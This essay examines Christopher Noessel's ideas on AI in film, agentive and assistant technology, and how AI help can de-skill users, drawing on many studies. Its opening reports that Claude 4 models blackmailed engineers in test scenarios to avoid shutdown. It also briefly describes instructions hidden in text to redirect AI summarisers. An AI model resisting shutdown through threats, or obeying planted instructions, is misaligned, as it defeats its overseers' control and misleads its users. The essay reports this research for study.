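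His rule that AI will mostly be what people program it to be needs its substance revised as well as its date. Engineers train a language model on enormous amounts of text and then try to correct its behaviour, rather than programming that behaviour line by line. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and the company had to investigate the cause. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had concentrated on ordinary chat and had not fully covered situations where the model acted on its own. In those situations, it fell back on what it had absorbed about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction.

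Noessel was right that a badly behaved AI is not simply born evil, and that the reason for its behavior is the interesting part. He was also right to dismiss the idea that people will always be able to spot a fake. He expected generated media to become indistinguishable from real media, and much of it now is.

### Effects on audiences and on AI models

Noessel assumed that AI stories influence audiences and did not test it. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes two studies that now give him some support. An opinion study from the University of Texas at Austin found that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI. In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative drew more hostile behaviour from it. Neither study shows that a more accurate film would lead anyone to vote or work differently, and his argument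 depends on this. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and supplied Noessel's list of AI myths, has also acted on the assumption that stories influence audiences, by helping to run a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI.

A newer worry is that stories about AI also influence AI systems. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained otherwise similar language models on different amounts of text about AI, then had them choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI cut this to 31 per cent, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51 per cent. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9 per cent, and most of that advantage remained after later training. The documents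 included research papers and news articles as well as fiction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from stories. The extra documents about misbehaving AIs also made no difference in scenarios they didn't cover.

Kutasov and colleagues tested fiction more directly and found that training Claude on invented stories about admirable AIs made it behave better, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. The kind of character may also matter. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on 6,000 stories about humans picked up traits mainly from the characters who most resembled an AI assistant. If the same holds for fictional machines, the soft-spoken HAL of *2001* would be a worse influence than the Terminator because HAL is more like an assistant.

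Researchers disagree about how much this matters. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that developers are spending a growing share of computing power on later training, so future models may be shaped less by the characters in their earlier training text. The piece offers this as an intuition rather than a proof.

If the effect is real, it complicates Noessel's advice. Most of his top ten are about AIs that deceive, control or kill people. He rated them highly because they illustrate real dangers, but they can also set a bad example for a model. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, argues for giving models better stories, and Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. On that evidence, film-makers could keep *Alien*, but they would also need to tell the story that Noessel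 found hardest to make interesting, in which the AI works well and the audience learns why.

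## AI agents, AI assistants and a growing worry about AI

Noessel's two books on AI are about products that designers can build now and how those products affect their users. *Designing Agentive Technology* (2017) covers technology that does a task for a user. *Designing Assistant Technology*, published on 17 March 2026, covers technology that helps users do the task themselves. He told Martelaro and Saffer that he had both ideas early on but wrote about agents first, because software designers had been making assistants for decades and he had nothing to add. He changed his mind after 2019, when he began to study how assistants can weaken their users' skills.

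### Four levels of agency

Noessel sorts technology by how much it leaves to the user. His standard examples are an automatic pet feeder for an agent and a navigation app for an assistant. The table gives other examples along this scale.

| Level | The user's part | Feeding a cat | Getting across town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tool | Does everything | A scoop | A paper map |
| Assistant | Does the task, with help | Scales that show when the portion is right | A navigation app |
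| Agent | Sets and adjusts the rules | A programmable feeder | A self-driving taxi |
| Automation | Almost none | A feeder with a fixed schedule | A driverless train on a loop |

In the 2017 book's FAQ, Noessel explains that the cat feeder has tools for telling a machine how to feed a cat, rather than being a tool for feeding one. The owner still has to refill it, clear food from its rotors and sometimes change the schedule. These jobs distinguish an agent from automation, and they are what the designer works on. In the 2026 book, he compares an assistant to a hunting dog, which works alongside its owner, and an agent to a guard dog, a comparison Kirkus Reviews repeats.

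One product can work at different levels. Predictive text, which Noessel discussed on the Rosenfeld Review podcast, is an assistant when it suggests a word and closer to an agent when it changes one automatically.

### Triggers, rules and misuse

Noessel writes in *Fait Accompli*, an excerpt from his 2017 book, that an agent watches a stream of data for a trigger, then applies rules and exceptions to decide whether and how to act. For the feeder, the stream is the time of day, the trigger is seven o'clock and the rule is to dispense 40 grams. An agent for air travel watches fares for weeks and may buy a ticket if the user has authorised it. An assistant for the same trip sets out the options and their drawbacks while the user chooses.

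An agent will eventually encounter a case that its rules don't cover. Rosenfeld Media's *Designing Agentive Technology* has a chapter, "Handoff and Takeback", about passing control between agent and user. If an automatic cat feeder jams, the owner can feed the cat by hand until the machine works again. That takes no skill, but a pilot or an engineer who has left a task to an agent for months may be out of practice when they have to take over at a critical moment.

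In a later chapter, Noessel considered how companies and criminals might misuse agents. Most users can't inspect an agent's code and aren't watching while it works, so it can serve someone else's interests without their noticing. In 2008 David Braue of CNET tested rumours that Apple's music shuffle wasn't random, and found that it seemed to favour songs from Apple's own shop and from certain record labels. Apple denied it. Software can also be prejudiced without anyone intending it, as when early face-recognition software from HP failed to recognise dark-skinned people.

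Companies can also game the data an agent reads, as they already do when they rewrite web pages to rise in search results. Noessel wanted outside experts to be able to examine agents, but he saw that this wouldn't protect a trustworthy agent from doctored data. Language models have made the problem worse, because an attacker can now hide instructions in ordinary text. In 2025 Noessel opened a talk at UX Australia with such an instruction as a joke, ordering any AI summariser to tell its user to watch the whole talk.

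In the 2026 FAQ, Noessel distinguishes "agentive" from "agentic", now a much more common word. He uses "agentic" for the architecture behind a product and "agentive" for what the product does for its user. The pet feeder is agentive without being agentic. A chatbot that runs several models to research a question while the user waits is agentic, but on his scale it is an assistant.

### How a good assistant can weaken its users

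The 2026 book describes five ways to assist people: helping them perceive, know, plan, perform and reflect. A colour-blind friend of Noessel's matches his ties with an app that helps him perceive colours by overlaying different stripes on them. Noessel's dentist uses a patient database to know where a patient works, though its AI summary of Noessel contained some nonsense. An assistant can help users plan by drafting courses of action, and perform by warning them when they go wrong. Helping users reflect, by questioning their goals and tactics, is the rarest kind of assistance, and Noessel found only two examples.

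An assistant can do any of these well and still leave its users less capable. In the opening chapter (*Sample Chapter*, 2026), Noessel recalls learning the roads of Houston in about six months with a book of street maps. After ten years around San Francisco, most of them with Google Maps, he still didn't know the roads there as well. He has given different numbers elsewhere, and he concedes that he was older and driving less in San Francisco. His team at IBM therefore tried to measure the effect.

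In his UX Australia talk, *Over-reliance and deskilling*, Noessel describes an experiment in which fifteen IBM volunteers made the same simulated drive across Seattle every day for a working week. The route had 12 decisions. From Monday to Thursday, a virtual phone told the volunteers where to turn. On Friday, the researchers told them the phone wasn't working and timed their hesitation at each junction. The volunteers took 48 per cent longer to decide than on Thursday.

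Another 15 people had the same directions on Monday and Tuesday, then switched to a version that showed only the destination or next landmark. It showed no warning while they were on the best route, a yellow warning if they chose a slower road, and a red one if they would have to turn back. On Friday, without the phone, this group decided 19 per cent faster than on Thursday.

The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The book gives the first group's average times as 02:57 and 04:02. That is an increase of 37 per cent if the times are in minutes and seconds, or 56 per cent if they are in decimal seconds, and neither matches the figure of 48 per cent. Noessel tells readers to be sceptical of the number and hopes someone will do better research. According to a summary of the book that the AI model Claude wrote for Noise Between Stations' *Designing Assistant Technology by Christopher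 Noessel*, he lost the data in a laptop crash, so that research may have to start from scratch.

The 19 per cent gain is also hard to interpret because it is measured against a slow day. On Thursday the second group had to think for themselves and, as Noessel says, lost time checking the phone. Comparing the two groups' Friday times would be a fairer test. The first group had never known the route, so their result shows that a tool can stop people learning, which is different from de-skilling, the loss of a skill they already had.

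### From de-skilling to over-reliance

The team's results did not impress IBM's business side. Colleagues pointed out that an AI is unavailable only about 0.01 per cent of the time, and that a worker can get a coffee while waiting for it to come back. Noessel told Martelaro and Saffer that some went further and said business leaders want de-skilled workers, because they can pay them less and fire them more easily.

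Noessel was dispirited for months. Then a colleague in IBM's research division told him about over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. This gave him an argument that applied to the 99.99 per cent of the time when the system is running normally. He reasoned that people who have lost a skill are worse at catching the mistakes an AI makes during that time, and that those mistakes harm their employer.

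His superiors asked him to try the idea on an IBM product, and his team worked on the part of Maximo that cities use to maintain bridges and tunnels. An inspector flies a drone around a bridge and uploads thousands of photographs. An AI picks out the few that seem to show defects, and an engineer confirms or rejects them. If the AI mistakes a shadow for a crack and the engineer agrees, a repair crew makes a wasted trip. The engineer may never look at a photograph of a real crack that the AI missed.

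### Human Goes First

Noessel's remedy is a pattern he calls "Human Goes First". In the Maximo design, it begins about once a quarter for each skill, when the engineer opens a photograph and finds the AI's marks missing. A message explains why. An engineer with an urgent job can press a snooze button, but only a limited number of times.

The engineer outlines any defects, names the type of each one and rates their confidence, while the AI examines the same photograph out of sight. The screen then shows both sets of findings together. If both found a defect, there is nothing more to do. If only the engineer found it, IBM can use the finding to improve the model. If only the AI found it, the engineer can take a short lesson. A lesson on corrosion, for example, reviews its causes, shows clear examples and gives a quiz that includes one picture without corrosion.

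The design compares the engineer with an AI that may itself be wrong. If only the AI marks a crack, the mark could be a false alarm, and the lesson would then train the engineer to see cracks that aren't there. The lesson also leaves out any defect that both of them miss. Using photographs of defects that inspectors have confirmed on site would deal with both problems.

Noessel would like the software to prompt struggling users more often and experts less, but his team didn't work out how. The feature was speculative when he showed it in 2025.

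### Testing the remedy

Human Goes First is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes users think before they accept an AI's answer. Others delay the answer, show only part of the explanation or require a checklist. Noessel tells designers to try Human Goes First before the others. He argues that it is the only one that gives users practice and so works against both over-reliance and de-skilling.

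Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 people. The participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, right three times in four, made suggestions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

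On questions where the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time. The figure was 8 per cent for those who saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, and 27 per cent for those with a forcing function. The forcing functions therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, they made no significant difference.

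The experiment supports Noessel's concern about wrong answers better than his own statistic does. He says that people perform 6.4 times worse with a wrong AI than with none, but he attributed the figure to a study of consultants in his talk and to a study of medical decisions on his slide. The experiment gives less support to his preferred remedy, since answering first worked no better than waiting or asking. Participants also over-relied on the AI even though they had used it for only a few minutes, too short a time to lose any skill. Practice may therefore preserve an engineer's ability to spot cracks without making the engineer more likely to use it during routine work, when the AI's marks are already on the screen.

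Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written drafts and the plans behind them, some of which contained errors. Asking people what a plan assumed reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't add to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and asking both questions was no improvement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of AI advice on psychiatric judgements about violence.

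The value of going first also depends on the time available. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 30 minutes, those who started without the language model wrote better essays. With 10 minutes, those who had it from the start did better. This difference supports including the snooze button.

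*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) adds to the evidence that AI help can weaken later unaided work, at least in the short term. In its reading task, people who had just used AI solved 76 per cent of the problems after losing access to it, compared with 89 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. The logic puzzle results in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) fit Noessel's theory more closely. Later performance depended more on how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked the AI for help.

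The best-known evidence that AI may erode professionals' skills is a 2025 study of colonoscopy. After their clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found growths called adenomas in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent before. Noessel cites this as a 20 per cent fall, which is about right, but he wrongly told his audience that the doctors were reading X-rays. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists serious objections to the study: it covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

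"Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), listed among the resources for Noessel's Rosenfeld Review episode, is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them, according to *PAUSE* (2026). Lower brain activity while using a tool does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. Some of the effect lasted when the ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, but only 18 participants remained for that session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). In *Comment on* (2026), a reply to the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues suggested interpreting the results more conservatively.

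Telling people how much they rely on AI is a gentler remedy than Noessel's and has the best experimental support. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI that gave full answers only on request, and then take a test without it. Between exercises, some participants received feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success on the test by about half. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect. A single session of fractions is very different from bridge inspection, but the feedback worked without hiding the AI's answers. None of these experiments tested a quarterly exercise for skilled staff.

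### Reluctant users and employers

When Noessel taught forcing functions at IBM's studio in Kochi, a student told him that "this cannot be designed", because users hate forcing functions and her job was to delight users. He calls that the old model of design. He argues that designers also have to measure how well people do the task, and find a point where both the results and the users' feelings are acceptable.

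"Hate" may be too strong a word. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether they would like to use each system often, the forcing functions averaged 3.62 out of 5 and suggestions that appeared immediately averaged 3.78. The difference was not significant, though people tended to prefer the systems with which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Users' opinions can also mislead designers. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, users thought the "what if" question was more helpful than the question that worked best.

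Noessel's more troubling point is that the people most prone to over-reliance are also the most likely to dislike these features and get around them. Buçinca and colleagues found some support for this. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions significantly improved the final choice of replacement only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Employers who want de-skilled staff are a harder problem, because a designer can't remove their motive. Noessel compares the situation to that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In his reading, they understood that machines would take over the expertise that made them hard to replace, and they weren't afraid of technology. He accepts many other kinds of de-skilling, such as the loss of hunting skills. He objects to losing cognitive skills because people need them to judge whether work is correct and whether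 anyone should be doing it.

Noessel's argument from over-reliance will persuade an employer only when the AI's mistakes are expensive. A city has a strong reason to keep its engineers in practice if the AI might miss a crack in a bridge. A company that uses AI to write routine marketing emails may decide that an occasional bad email costs less than employing a skilled writer.

### Two answers about AI doom

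In the FAQs of both books, the same heckler calls Noessel "just another cheerleader for the future" and accuses him of bringing on AI doom. In 2017 Noessel answered that narrow AI, unlike general AI, "gets safer as it gets smarter". He also thought the rules people write for their agents could one day help a general AI understand how humans like to be treated.

His own work gives reasons to doubt both claims. When a narrow AI makes fewer mistakes, its users have less reason to look for the ones that remain. The agents' rules would record how people like their homes heated and their cats fed, along with any prejudice and commercial bias that had got into them. They would contain little about what to do when people want incompatible things.

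In 2026 he answered the heckler differently: "I am more worried now than I was then." He writes that "it's-just-business" types are replacing workers and making those who remain do more with less, and he apologises if his book on agents encouraged them. IBM had laid him off the year before, in what he called "the big AI layoff". He mainly fears that AI will increase inequality and concentrate wealth and power. He says less about people losing control of AI, although several of the imperatives in "Untold AI" were about that.

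Noessel thinks the solutions are mostly political and offers the book as a "design antidote". He favours assistants because they are "meaningless without someone to assist", so a company that invests in them has to keep some people. That reasoning might not hold for general AI, because an employer whose AI could do the whole job would need neither the assistant nor the person. Noessel wrote a chapter on the subject, "Assistants in an Era of General AI", together with a language model.
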